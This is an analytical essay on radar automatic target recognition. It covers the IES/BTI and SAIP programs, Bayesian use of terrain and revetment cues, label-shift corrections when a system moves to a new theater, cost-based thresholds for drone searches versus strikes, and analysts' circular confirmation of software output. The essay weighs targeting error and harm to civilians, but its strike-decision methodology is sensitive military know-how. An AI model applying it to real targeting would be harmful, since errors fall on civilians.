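The first step, which marked possible vehicles, was meant to find more than 90 percent of the vehicles in an image, even if more than half of its detections were false. The team accepted the false detections because an analyst who had to search the image again for missed vehicles would have gained little from the software. The later steps also could not recognize a battalion if the first step had missed most of its vehicles.

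The software then relied on context to remove false alarms. The team prepared map layers for each theater in advance. One layer marked "no-go" ground, where vehicles could not be, and the software deleted every detection there. Another rated how well the remaining ground suited a unit moving or taking up a position.

The software next threw out areas where detections were too dense to be a military unit, which were usually towns or patches of radar noise. It grouped the remaining detections into clusters about the size of a company or battalion and ranked those clusters using the terrain ratings.

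The clusters then entered a Bayesian network. Each node held the competing explanations for one cluster, such as an armoured battalion, an artillery battalion, a battalion of unknown type, or no unit. As in Levitt's design, links ran upward from companies to battalions and larger units. Each piece of evidence entered at only one level, and the network passed its effect up and down, which guarded against double counting. To save time, the software dropped weak explanations, except for "no unit", which it always kept.

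In a first blind test, Esch ran the system on 33 images, which showed different ground from the 18 used for tuning. The system found 45 of 74 battalions, found part of nine more, and missed 20 completely. A battalion counted as found if the system's report included at least half of its vehicles. Of the 87 battalions the system reported, 11 consisted entirely of false detections. These results fell well short of the program's goal of 90 percent correctness. The true figures may have been worse, because the answer key left out any vehicle that analysts could not see in the radar image.

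A later Army test used images of Iraqi forces from the 1991 Gulf War. *Bayesian inference-based fusion of radar imagery, military forces and tactical terrain models* (Levitt, Winter and colleagues, 1995) reports that expert analysts performed 260 percent better on average when they started from the system's results. The gain is large, but it measures the analyst and the software together, and an analyst can overrule a cue that has stopped working.

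### What changed in the desert

Esch rated how much each source of evidence contributed in the two theaters:

| Source of evidence | Europe | Southwest Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detection | Low | High |
| Terrain | High | Low |
| Clustering | Medium | High |
| Combining units into larger ones | High | Medium |
| Comparison with unit models | High | Medium |
| Identifying the type of unit | Medium | Low |

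Every rating changed between the two theaters. The ratings are the development team's judgements, without separate accuracy figures for each theater, but the pattern makes sense. A terrain map removes many false alarms in Europe, where woods, towns and rivers restrict where a column can go, but few in open desert, where vehicles can cross much of the ground. The desert also has fewer trees and buildings to produce false detections, so a bright spot there is stronger evidence of a target by itself.

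Four ideas worked in both theaters, and Esch valued flexibility most. The team kept everything specific to a theater or an army in databases, rules and adjustable numbers, so moving to a new theater did not require new software. The software also converted detections to map coordinates early, which let the later steps work with any sensor. Bayesian inference let the team recalibrate each source of evidence easily, and Esch warned that a system without this ability "may be left fighting the last war". Because the system worked from coarse to fine, it could keep the label "battalion, type unknown" when the details didn't fit any model. These ideas are all ways of handling cues, and the team still had to determine the strength of each cue again in the new theater.

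Matching vehicles to textbook formations, such as a V or a line, was one of three other ideas that fell short, and it failed for different reasons in each theater. In Europe, units moved often and did not keep to the classical shapes on the march, at halts or in assembly areas. In Southwest Asia, units of every type had similar patterns or none, so a match was weak evidence of which type was present. In both theaters, a few undetected vehicles could spoil a match. Artillery was the exception, because guns tend to be placed in regular patterns for physical reasons.

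Map registration, which lines up an image with a map, failed because mapmakers shift features to keep maps legible. They may, for example, draw a road and a river further apart than they are. A system that uses the map to measure a vehicle's distance from the road then gets that distance wrong. Esch recommended using reference data made from images instead.

ATR in the narrow sense, software that identifies each vehicle from its appearance, was too slow at the time and rarely covered all the vehicle types on a real battlefield. SCSP also describes the recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s as brittle when weather, lighting or terrain changed.

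### The launcher and the trucks move

The invented launchers and trucks show how large the error can be. In the original theater, where revetments held 60 percent of the launchers and 2 percent of the trucks, a matching vehicle in a revetment had an 85.8 percent chance of being a launcher. Now the system moves to a theater where they hold 20 percent of the launchers and 10 percent of the trucks, perhaps because this army hides its launchers in towns and digs in its supply vehicles. The likelihood ratio falls from 30 to 2. There is still one launcher for every 99 trucks, and the recognizer still reads the vehicles themselves equally well, so:

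posterior odds = 1:99 × 20 × 2 = 40:99  
probability of a launcher = 40 ÷ (40 + 99) = 28.8 percent

Unless someone changes the ratio, the system still multiplies by 30 and reports 85.8 percent. Worse, an operator may have no reason to suspect it:

| Matching vehicles, per 10,000 vehicles | Original theater | New theater |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers in revetments | 48 | 16 |
| Trucks in revetments | 8 | 40 |
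| Total reported at 85.8% | 56 | 56 |
| Launchers in the open, reported at 7.6% | 32 | 64 |

The system makes the same number of high-confidence reports in both theaters. The match is a coincidence of these figures, but it shows why a steady number of alerts is no evidence that a cue still works. The system also assigns too low a probability to launchers in the open, where a matching vehicle now has a 15.2 percent chance of being a launcher.

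### Three changes and what can correct them

In this example, the cue's relation to the target changed. Similar symptoms can appear when the target becomes more or less common, or when the cue looks different to the sensor. Each of these three changes needs a different remedy, and using the wrong one can do harm.

**How common the target is.** Suppose that only the number of launchers changes, from one vehicle in 100 to one in 400. The designer can then correct the system's output without retraining anything. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, give the standard formula, which in simpler notation is

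P_new(class | image) = *w*(class) × P_old(class | image) ÷ *S*

where *w*(class) is the new prior of the class divided by its old prior, and *S* is the sum of *w* × P_old over all the classes. For the vehicle in the revetment:

launcher: 0.858 × (0.0025 ÷ 0.01) = 0.215  
truck: 0.142 × (0.9975 ÷ 0.99) = 0.143  
probability of a launcher = 0.215 ÷ (0.215 + 0.143) = 60 percent

The formula assumes that P(image | class) has not changed. Since the image includes the surroundings, this assumption holds only if launchers and trucks look the same as before and each use revetments as often as before.

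The new prior can come from intelligence reports, or the software can estimate it from unlabelled images. To do this, the software starts with a guess, corrects every vehicle's probability with the formula, and takes the average as its next guess, repeating until the estimate stops changing. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) credit this method to Saerens and colleagues and warn that it needs calibrated probabilities, which modern networks generally don't produce. The designer therefore has to calibrate the network first. Newer versions, such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), still assume that each class looks the same as before.

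This method increases the error in the new theater, where launchers are as common as before and only the use of revetments has changed. The software detects about four times as many vehicles in revetments as before. Because it still counts a revetment as strong evidence of a launcher, its estimate of the launcher share settles at 3.6 percent of vehicles, when the true share is still 1 percent. This raises the reported probability that a matching vehicle in a revetment is a launcher from 85.8 to 96 percent, but the correct figure is 28.8 percent.

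The relationship between a cue and the target can change even when the overall target rate does not. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) gives a medical example. In one population, a disease affects 20 percent of younger people and 40 percent of older people. In another, it affects 10 percent and 50 percent. If the two age groups are equally large, the overall rate is 30 percent in both populations, so a method that looks only for a change in the overall rate will make no correction.

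The remedy keeps the formula above but replaces each prior with the probability of the class given the cue. In the original theater, the odds that a vehicle in a revetment was a launcher, before considering its appearance, were 30:99. In the new one they are 2:99, one-fifteenth as high. Dividing the system's odds of 600:99 by 15 gives 40:99, a probability of 28.8 percent. This requires a weaker assumption than before, because launchers and trucks in revetments must each look as they did in the original theater, but the share of each that uses revetments may change.

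A designer can also estimate the new relation without labels from the new theater, much as Eastwood and colleagues' method does. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) treats each combination of class and cue, such as "launcher in a revetment", as its own class and estimates how common each combination is by the same repeated guessing. The training images need labels for both the cue and the class. In tests on coloured digits and chest X-rays, when the cue was strongly linked to the class in either direction, the adapted models did better than models trained to ignore the cue.

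With a target as rare as a launcher, though, the estimate is rough. In the new theater, about 1,010 of the 10,000 vehicles stand in revetments, and 56 of those match a launcher's appearance. Trucks alone would produce about 40 matches, so the excess suggests about 20 launchers. But chance could easily move that estimate anywhere from 3 to 37, which puts the probability that a matching vehicle is a launcher between about 6 and 43 percent. This range is low enough to show that 85.8 percent is wrong but too wide to provide a reliable new figure.

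A cue may look different to the sensor in a new theater, either because the cue itself has changed or because the sensor has. An army may build its revetments from bulldozed sand instead of concrete, or a different radar may show the same wall differently. *Causality matters in medical imaging* separates these two cases. If only the scanner differs, engineers can try to make the new images resemble the old ones, for instance by matching their resolution and brightness, though more elaborate methods can make the results worse when the classes have also become more or less common. If the cue itself looks different, no correction is possible without strong assumptions about how its appearance has changed. Radar recognizers are very sensitive to changes of scene, as the 74-point fall in accuracy on ATRNet-STAR showed.

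This change needs new labels, but they take fairly little work. Someone has to mark the revetments in a sample of local images, but doesn't need to know what is parked in them. The sample should include plenty of ground without revetments, because false walls can do more damage than missed ones. Suppose crews behave as in the original theater, but the software detects only one wall in three. It then reports walls around 20 percent of launchers and 0.67 percent of trucks, so the ratio between the two rates is still 30. If it also mistakes sand dunes for walls beside 5 percent of the remaining launchers and trucks, the ratio falls to about 4.

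A designer can find out which change has happened by adapting a method built for hospitals, described in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024). The method compares new images with a reference set, using both the classifier's outputs and general features of the images. If the two sets differ, the software estimates how common the disease is in the new images and resamples the reference set to match. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed.

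Outputs and features both need to be compared. Comparing outputs was better at detecting a change in how common a disease was, but with 250 mammography exams it detected only 25 percent of the changes in scanner, while almost all the feature-based tests detected at least 80 percent. The method has no separate category for a changed cue, so if trucks in a new theater have moved into revetments, it might report only that the images look different, and an analyst would still have to find out why.

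| What changed | Correction without new labels | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| How common launchers are | Yes, with calibrated probabilities | How each class looks and how often it uses revetments |
| How revetments relate to launchers | Possible, but rough when launchers are rare | How each class looks inside and outside revetments |
| How revetments look to the sensor | Not reliably; someone has to mark local revetments | How each class uses revetments, if the old ratio is to be kept |

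### How far detectors fall on unfamiliar backgrounds

These corrections assume that the recognizer still detects the vehicle, but an unfamiliar background can prevent that. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) found this by moving objects in photographs to new surroundings and testing five modern detectors on the edited images.

They first needed a measure of how well an object fits a scene. They ran a separate detector over about 1.8 million photographs in 365 scene categories, and recorded which of 80 kinds of object appeared where. From this they calculated normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

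NPMI = log₂ [P(object, scene) ÷ (P(object) × P(scene))] ÷ [−log₂ P(object, scene)]

The score is positive if the two occur together more often than by chance, zero if they are unrelated, and negative if they occur together less often. Pizza scored 0.87 with a pizzeria, about zero with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a zen garden. By the same formula, launchers and revetments would score 0.62 in the original theater and 0.11 in the new one.

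Zlotnikov and colleagues made about 132,000 test samples from 4,952 photographs. In some, they rotated, shrank, enlarged or moved one object and filled the gap it left. In others, they replaced the background with plain colour, a gradient or noise. In the test closest to a change of theater, they put single objects into real scenes with high, medium or low NPMI scores.

In those new scenes the detectors missed 90 to 227 percent more objects than in the original photographs. At a 227 percent increase, 5 misses would become about 16. False alarms fell by 33 to 61 percent, so an operator who judged a newly moved system by its false alarms would think it had improved. The usual summary score fell by only 7 to 22 percent, which hid much of both changes.

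Lowering the reporting threshold recovered only part of the loss, because the detector often proposed no suitable box, even at low confidence. In the least compatible scenes, the share of objects with any suitable proposed box fell by 22.5 percent, while the detector's average confidence in the boxes it proposed fell by only 3.3 percent. This matters for a design like IES/BTI's, which depends on a permissive first step and can't use context to recover a vehicle that step never marked.

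Detectors did best in scenes of middling compatibility and somewhat worse in the most compatible ones. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors associate a familiar setting with a narrow range of lighting, size and position, which a pasted object may not match. Pasting can't be the whole explanation, because unaltered photographs showed a milder version of the same pattern. The detectors missed 29 to 66 percent more of the objects in the least compatible fifth than in the middle fifth, and 8 to 23 percent more in the most compatible fifth. But objects in odd places may also be smaller or partly hidden, so compatibility may not explain all of that difference.

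All of these results come from everyday photographs of animals, furniture, cars and the like, taken mostly at ground level, so the percentages can't predict how a radar recognizer would do in a desert. The benchmark is more useful as a design for a local test, in which staff place known vehicles in the new theater's surroundings and count the misses. It also suggests that adding altered images to the training data is a partial remedy. One detector retrained with about 11,000 of them added missed 9 to 21 percent fewer objects in ordinary photographs, depending on the type of alteration.

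### A checking procedure

Esch advised verifying the statistics behind a system's rules for each adversary and theater. For a single cue such as the revetment, this takes four steps.

**1. Local count.** Analysts identify a sample of launchers and trucks in the new theater and record how many of each stand in revetments. The revetment must not influence the identification. *Binary diagnostic tests*, a statistics text, gives the same rule for medical studies, where whoever establishes the true diagnosis must not know the test result. The analysts also should not look for vehicles mainly in revetments, but could follow moving vehicles to wherever they park.

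**2. Collect enough examples for a usable ratio.** If *a* of *n*₁ launchers and *b* of *n*₀ trucks stand in revetments, the text gives an error factor of

exp(1.96 × √(1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₀))

Dividing and multiplying the measured ratio by this factor gives a 95 percent range. Simel, Samsa and Matchar (1991), in *Likelihood ratios with confidence*, proposed working backwards from the range one wants to the number of cases needed. For the new theater, with 20 percent of the launchers and 10 percent of the trucks in revetments:

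| Launchers identified | Trucks identified | Range for the ratio | Probability for a matching vehicle in a revetment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.5 to 7.9 | 9 to 61% |
| 50 | 200 | 1.0 to 4.0 | 17 to 45% |
| 120 | 1,000 | 1.3 to 3.0 | 21 to 38% |

Ten launchers are enough to reject the old ratio of 30, but it takes about 50 to be reasonably sure that the revetment helps at all. Extra trucks can't make up for a shortage of launchers, since with 10 launchers and unlimited trucks the range would still run from 0.6 to 6.9. Repeated images of one launcher count once. The formula is only approximate when *a* or *b* is very small. Until the count is large enough, the designer can set the ratio to 1, so the system relies on appearance alone and reports 16.8 percent.

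**3. The new ratio should expire on a fixed date** and return to 1 unless somebody has repeated the count. A few months might suit a revetment, while a formation might need checking after every major move. A new enemy unit, the start of air attacks, a change of season or a different sensor should bring the date forward. Opponents also change their habits once they learn that a cue gives them away, so a successful strike on launchers in revetments is a reason to count again.

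**4. Signs of failure.** Some signs that a cue has failed are visible without labels. In the example, the share of all vehicles that stand in revetments rises from 2.6 to 10.1 percent. The share of vehicles in revetments that look like launchers falls from 22 to 5.5 percent, close to the 4.7 percent for vehicles in the open. When those two rates are so close, the revetment cue can't distinguish launchers from trucks very well.

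Following up the system's reports is better still, as long as the confirmation doesn't rely on the revetment. If the system reports ten vehicles at 85.8 percent and that figure is right, eight or nine should be launchers, and the chance of finding three or fewer is about one in 10,000. Ten follow-ups can therefore be enough to expose a cue that has failed this badly.

Follow-ups can't reveal launchers the system never reported. To check for these misses, analysts need a list of launchers located by other means, such as radio intercepts or reports from the ground, and should see how many of them the system found.

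## Deciding which decisions a cue may influence

A cue that is good enough to direct a search may be too weak to identify a target. A commander with a fresh count of revetments knows how likely a vehicle is to be a launcher, but still has to decide what to do about it. In the original theater, a matching vehicle in a revetment is a launcher 85.8 percent of the time, so about one in seven is a truck. That is reliable enough to justify sending a drone to take a closer look, but not firing a missile.

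### Setting the bar by the cost of errors

Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm, and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule in odds form to describe how a radiologist decides whether to recommend treatment.

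Suppose that overlooking a launcher is 9 times as bad as wasting a drone flight. Sending the drone is then justified if the probability that the vehicle is a launcher exceeds 1 ÷ 10, or 10 percent. If hitting a civilian truck is 99 times as bad as letting a launcher go, the threshold for a strike is 99 percent. A vehicle at 85.8 percent exceeds the threshold for the flight but not for the strike. If the software has counted the revetment twice and reports 99.5 percent, the vehicle exceeds both thresholds, although the evidence justifies only the flight.

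The odds form also gives the amount of evidence each decision needs. With one launcher for every 99 trucks, the combined likelihood ratio has to exceed

search: (1 ÷ 9) ÷ (1 ÷ 99) = 11  
strike: 99 ÷ (1 ÷ 99) = 9,801

The revetment, with a ratio of 30, is enough on its own to justify using the drone. Combined with a matching appearance, it gives a ratio of 600, so a strike would need additional independent evidence with a ratio of at least 16. A sharper image might provide that, but a second report based on the same revetment would not be independent.

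The bar also affects how precisely anyone needs to know the cue's strength. Counts of only 10 launchers and 100 trucks left the probability between about 59 and 95 percent. That whole range lies above the 10 percent bar and below the 99 percent bar, so a larger count probably wouldn't change either decision. If a false alarm were 9 times as bad as a miss, the bar would be 90 percent, which is inside that range, and the larger count would be worth making.

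The revetment probably should not count toward a strike decision. Suppose a sharper image raises the appearance ratio to 400. With the revetment, the odds of a launcher are 12,000:99, a probability of 99.2 percent, which is just over the bar. But if the revetment's ratio has fallen to 2, as in the new theater, the true probability is 89 percent, and one such vehicle in nine is a truck. A safer rule is that the case for a strike must pass the bar both with the context and with the context's ratio set to 1. Here it fails without the context, at 80 percent. The rule requires both tests because context can also count against a launcher, and ignoring it would then make a strike easier to justify. This protects against an outdated ratio, but some launchers will escape that the formula alone would have allowed the commander to hit.

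How heavily to weigh each error is a judgement that a commander should make before the mission, when no particular vehicle is on the screen. This judgement doesn't replace the legal duties that apply to any attack. The formula also assumes a choice between acting and doing nothing, but between the two thresholds, the best choice is often to look again.

### Where SAIP used context

In the 1990s DARPA developed Semi-Automated IMINT Processing (SAIP), where IMINT means image intelligence. The system used an object's surroundings at several points between the radar and the final report. Its designers had in mind the Global Hawk, an unmanned aircraft whose radar was expected to cover about 140,000 square kilometres a day, roughly the area of North Korea. Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997) report in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* that seven analysts and a supervisor typically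 took about half an hour to produce a target report. With SAIP, two analysts and a supervisor could produce one within five minutes. The five-minute limit came from studies of how to catch mobile missile launchers, according to Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues (1998) in *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation*.

The software worked in this order:

1. A detector marked objects brighter than the ground around them, and a second step measured features such as length and width.
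2. Several modules then assessed each object's surroundings and history. They covered terrain delimitation, the identification of man-made clutter, grouping with other objects, and change detection against earlier images.
3. A thresholding step weighted the scores from the first two steps and combined them into one measure of "target likeness". It rejected low-scoring objects and ranked the rest. The designers wanted it to reduce false alarms by a factor of up to about a hundred.
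4. A classifier sharpened the image of each remaining object and compared it with stored radar images of known vehicles, leaving out the pixels that showed only ground.
5. Force-structure analysis compared the positions of the detections with the known deployment patterns of units such as tank battalions.
6. The software cut the imagery into screens of about 10 square kilometres and put those with high-priority vehicles or units at the front of the analysts' queue.

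The software therefore used context before and after the appearance classifier, but not inside it. Context first helped reject candidates, so the software could discard a launcher in an unlikely place without comparing it with a picture of a launcher. It was used again after classification to promote candidates, when a group of vehicles that resembled an important unit could move a whole screen up the queue.

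The analyst still decided what each vehicle was. According to Novak and colleagues, the analyst reviewed the classifier's label, its confidence, the sharpened image and the best-matching stored images. The analyst could then add, change or delete detections, request a sharper radar image, and write the report. This check was necessary because the classifier could mislabel vehicles that were not in its library. In a test with one-metre images, it labelled a Humvee, a light military vehicle, as one of the library's ten vehicles in 110 of 194 images.

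SAIP's designers also considered what rejection might hide. They once thought of organizing the analysts' work around the areas where the software had found a unit, but decided instead that an analyst must examine all the imagery, at least at low resolution. This safeguard was sensible but not strong for single vehicles, because the planned overview display shrank images twelvefold, which would reduce a twelve-metre launcher to about one pixel, and the schedule allowed an analyst about two minutes per screen.

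It is unclear how much the context modules helped, because Novak and colleagues left terrain and change detection out of their main performance test. The test used 30 square kilometres of ground without targets and 1,528 images of military vehicles. The detector alone found 95 percent of the vehicles, with 905 false alarms. Scores based on each object's own radar return and the pixels close around it reduced the false alarms to 30, with 90 percent of the vehicles still detected. The classifier then reduced the false alarms to 3, with 80 percent still detected. This left few false alarms for a terrain map to remove on that ground. Sisterson and colleagues report that the full system ran reliably in two military exercises in 1997 and that the analysts seemed pleased with it, but reliable operation is not evidence that it detected targets accurately.

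### Rejecting candidates and promoting them

In the drone search, the two uses can fail very differently. If the recognizer uses appearance alone, every matching vehicle has a 16.8 percent chance of being a launcher, passes the 10 percent bar and gets a visit. If it also uses the revetment, the chance for matching vehicles in the open drops to 7.6 percent, which is below the bar, so they get no visit.

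| Per 10,000 vehicles | Flights | Launchers visited | Matching launchers not visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance only, either theater | 476 | 80 | 0 |
| With the revetment cue, original theater | 56 | 48 | 32 |
| With the same ratio, new theater | 56 | 16 | 64 |

If a missed launcher counts as much as nine wasted flights, using the cue is worthwhile in the original theater. It avoids 388 wasted flights and misses 32 launchers, which count as much as 288 wasted flights. In the new theater, it avoids only 356 wasted flights and misses 64 launchers, which count as much as 576, so the search would go better without it.

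Most of that loss comes from rejection. The 40 trucks that the cue wrongly promotes cost 40 flights, and the drone's operators discover each mistake when they arrive. Nobody discovers the 64 launchers in the open, because nobody looks. In a strike the position is reversed. A harmless truck promoted because it stands in a suspicious place may be destroyed, whereas a launcher wrongly rejected is still there to be examined again, at least for a while. The permissions should therefore differ:

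| | In a search | In a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Context promotes a candidate | Yes, since an error wastes a flight | No, if appearance alone would not pass the bar |
| Context rejects a candidate | Only where a target is almost impossible, such as a truck in a deep lake | Yes, since someone can look again |

When time runs out, ranking candidates has the same effect as rejecting those at the bottom of the list. SAIP's classifier worked down its list for a limited time and passed the rest on unclassified. A lone launcher in an unusual place would tend to rank near the bottom.

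A search that can't visit everything should still visit a random sample of what it rejects. Visiting one in ten of the matching vehicles in the open would take 42 extra flights and find about 3 launchers in the original theater and 6 in the new one, so the change would become visible after a few rounds.

### When the analyst confirms a cue with itself

An analyst who reads "launcher, 85.8 percent" and then notices the earth wall may become more confident, although the software has already used the wall to reach that figure. Counting the wall again raises the probability to 99.5 percent, which exceeds the threshold for a strike. This is called circular confirmation, and it can happen even when the software has counted the evidence correctly.

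The mistake can also affect later decisions. SAIP passed the analysts' decisions to its change-detection module as confirmation of what the objects were. A truck accepted as a launcher because of its revetment could then have entered the record for later images as a launcher. If analysts use such records to count how often launchers stand in revetments, the count will appear to support the cue, even though the cue influenced the records.

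The best evidence on this comes from medicine. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with and without an AI system's probabilities and with and without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their judgments toward them, but their accuracy did not improve on average, and it fell when the predictions were in the uncertain middle range. The clinical history, which the AI had not used, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent.

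To explain this, they fitted a model of how people combine the two sources:

log(stated odds) = *b* × log(ratio from the AI) + *d* × log(own odds)

A person who combines them correctly has *b* and *d* equal to 1 and uses the ratio that the AI's output adds to what that person already knows. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. The organizers had told them that the AI used only the X-ray they were looking at, so telling people about an overlap is apparently not enough to make them account for it.

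In the launcher example, the two errors can hide each other. After seeing the wall, the analyst's odds are 30:99. The recognizer's report has a likelihood ratio of 600, but it should multiply the odds by only 20 for someone who already knows about the wall, which gives a probability of about 86 percent. An analyst who multiplies by 600 instead reaches 99.5 percent. An analyst who makes the same mistake but gives the report half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5) reaches 88 percent, which is nearly right by luck. Training that analyst to trust the software more would make the result worse.

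*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) examines when such help does harm. In its model, a person and an AI draw on partly shared evidence, and the person ignores the overlap. If the overlap is small, the AI's advice helps. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, but a strong one can improve them. If it is large, it is always better for the person or the AI to decide alone. An analyst who looks at the same radar image as the recognizer probably has a large overlap with it. The model assumes that people never learn to account for the overlap, which may be too pessimistic. Still, the result suggests giving the analyst evidence that the recognizer lacks, such as an image from another sensor or an intercepted radio signal.

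### Labels can change what people see

A label can affect how an image looks to analysts as well as their arithmetic, which makes circular confirmation harder to correct. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 volunteers a photograph of a robber and three faces that software had supposedly returned as possible matches. All three were similar-looking people, presumably innocent. The study randomly assigned the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, volunteers rated the face with the highest score 4.21 for similarity to the robber, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others.

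A second task replaced the scores with random facts about each man. Of the 84 volunteers who picked a culprit, 51 percent chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, 26 percent the man who had been in prison at the time, and 23 percent the man who had served in the Coast Guard. The confidence scores had no such effect. The two tasks used different faces and men of different races, so the experiment can't show whether facts about a man bias people more than a confidence score does.

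Skill seems to offer limited protection against contextual bias. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025), 195 people watched 36 short videos in the style of security footage and judged whether a face matched the person in each. Before some judgements, they read a statement that the face did or did not match. People who were better at recognizing faces were no less influenced by these statements, although only one participant scored as high as people with exceptional ability usually do.

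When the right person was present, telling participants that the face matched made them faster, more confident and more accurate. This fits a common defence of context, that examiners who know more make better decisions. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled the whole path from examination to verdict. He found that when irrelevant information leads examiners to accept a match on weaker evidence, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly.

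A revetment is real evidence, unlike a criminal record in a comparison of faces, so hiding it from the analyst permanently would be wasteful. But *Biased and Biasing* warns that even relevant information can bias an examiner who sees it too early. It mentions the FBI's mistaken fingerprint identification of Brandon Mayfield. An official review found that circular reasoning had played a role in that case.

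### Showing the vehicle first

The usual remedy in forensic science is linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners study the evidence itself before they learn anything else about the case. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the rules for what follows: begin with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For a radar image, this could work as follows:

1. The screen shows the vehicle and its shadow, with the surroundings masked and no label.
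2. The analyst records what the vehicle looks like and how likely it is to be a launcher.
3. The screen reveals the surroundings, and the analyst records any change and the reason for it.
4. The screen reveals the recognizer's scores. The analyst can revise the judgement again, but the earlier versions stay in the log.

At coarse resolution, the analyst will often be unable to name the vehicle at the second step. If so, any later confidence in the identification must have come from the surroundings or the software.

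Having the analyst record an answer first has a drawback. Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared radiologists who saw an AI's findings at the start with others who first recorded a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording an answer first may therefore reduce people's overreliance on the software but make them overconfident in their own judgment. When the analyst and the recognizer disagree about a possible strike, the procedure should require an answer from a second analyst who has seen neither of theirs.

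Unmasking each candidate in stages also takes too long when analysts have about two minutes for a screen that may hold dozens of them. They don't need to do it in a search, where an error wastes a flight. The procedure is worth the time for the few vehicles that somebody proposes to attack.

Stewart and Kukucka suggest mixing the faces of people known to be innocent into the list of candidates. The military equivalent is to slip in images of known trucks in revetments. The share of these trucks that analysts call launchers then directly measures how much the revetment is influencing them.

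### What to display and log

A single figure of 85.8 percent doesn't show whether the vehicle looks like a launcher or merely stands where launchers stand. In SAIP, the terrain and change scores had already gone into one combined measure before the classifier ran. A better display would keep the parts separate:

| Item | For the vehicle in the revetment |
|---|---|
| Prior | One launcher for every 99 trucks |
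| Appearance score | Ratio of 20, or 16.8 percent with the prior |
| Context score | Ratio of 30 |
| Cues used | Revetment, visible in this image |
| Basis of the statistics | 10 launchers and 100 trucks, with the theater, the date of the count and the date it expires |
| Combined probability | 85.8 percent, with a range of 59 to 95 |
| Permitted uses | Search: yes. Strike: no |

The appearance score measures appearance alone only if the network that produces it never received the surroundings as input. The dates show the analyst whether the ratio has expired. Naming the cue lets the analyst check whether the wall exists or the software misclassified a sand dune as a wall.

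The log should hold all of this, together with the software version and each of the analyst's judgements in order. Supervisors can then check the judgements for circular confirmation. An analyst who goes from 17 to 86 percent on seeing the revetment has weighted it correctly. If the same analyst then goes from 86 to 99 percent on seeing the recognizer's combined score, with no new evidence, the analyst has probably counted the revetment twice.

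Rejected candidates also belong in the log, each with the cue that counted against it. When a launcher is later found where the software had rejected a candidate, the designer can check which cue led to the rejection and which other candidates were rejected because of it.

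## How reliance on surroundings leads to targeting errors

A recognizer that uses surroundings well usually makes fewer mistakes overall, but the remaining mistakes can mostly affect people who are in the wrong place, such as a driver who parks a truck behind an old earth wall. Investigators have found the same pattern in real strikes, where people drew wrong conclusions from a place or an association, mostly without using a recognizer.

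### Fewer errors, but in one place

In the earlier example of an area with 100 launchers and 9,900 trucks, 60 of the launchers and 198 of the trucks stand in revetments. The appearance test passes 80 percent of the launchers and 4 percent of the trucks. A designer could use this test alone, or accept only vehicles that pass it and are also in revetments. A third option is to accept only vehicles in revetments but relax the appearance test so that it passes 95 percent of launchers and 30 percent of trucks.

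| Rule | Launchers found | Trucks flagged | Total errors | Risk for a truck in a revetment | Risk for a truck in the open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance alone | 80 | 396 | 416 | 4% | 4% |
| Revetment and the same appearance test | 48 | 8 | 60 | 4% | 0% |
| Revetment and a laxer appearance test | 57 | 59 | 102 | 30% | 0% |

The third rule makes about a quarter as many total errors (flagged trucks plus missed launchers) as appearance alone. But it has a 30 percent chance of mistaking a truck in a revetment for a launcher, seven and a half times the risk with appearance alone.

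The second rule uses context only to rule out vehicles that are not in a revetment, so it protects trucks in the open without changing the risk to trucks in revetments. That risk rises when a rule lets the revetment make up for a poor match.

A designer could easily end up with something like the third rule. Detectors that adjust the prior from place to place, like Blacknell's, accept a weaker echo where a target is more likely. A neural network trained on whole images can learn to do the same without anyone choosing a threshold. The third rule finds 9 more launchers than the second but also flags 51 more trucks, which may be a good trade-off in a drone search and a very bad one in a strike.

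The problem does not show up in the usual summary figures. The third rule flags 59 of 9,900 trucks, or 0.6 percent, compared with 4 percent for appearance alone, so a test report could truthfully state that the new system is nearly seven times safer for civilian trucks.

The drivers at risk are also likely to be the same people every day. Suppose a farm has taken over an abandoned site and keeps its trucks behind the walls. If the recognizer's errors were independent from day to day, a truck parked there for five days would have an 83 percent chance of being flagged at least once, compared with 18 percent if the recognizer used appearance alone. In practice the errors would probably repeat, because a truck looks much the same each day, so some trucks would be flagged nearly every time and others hardly ever.

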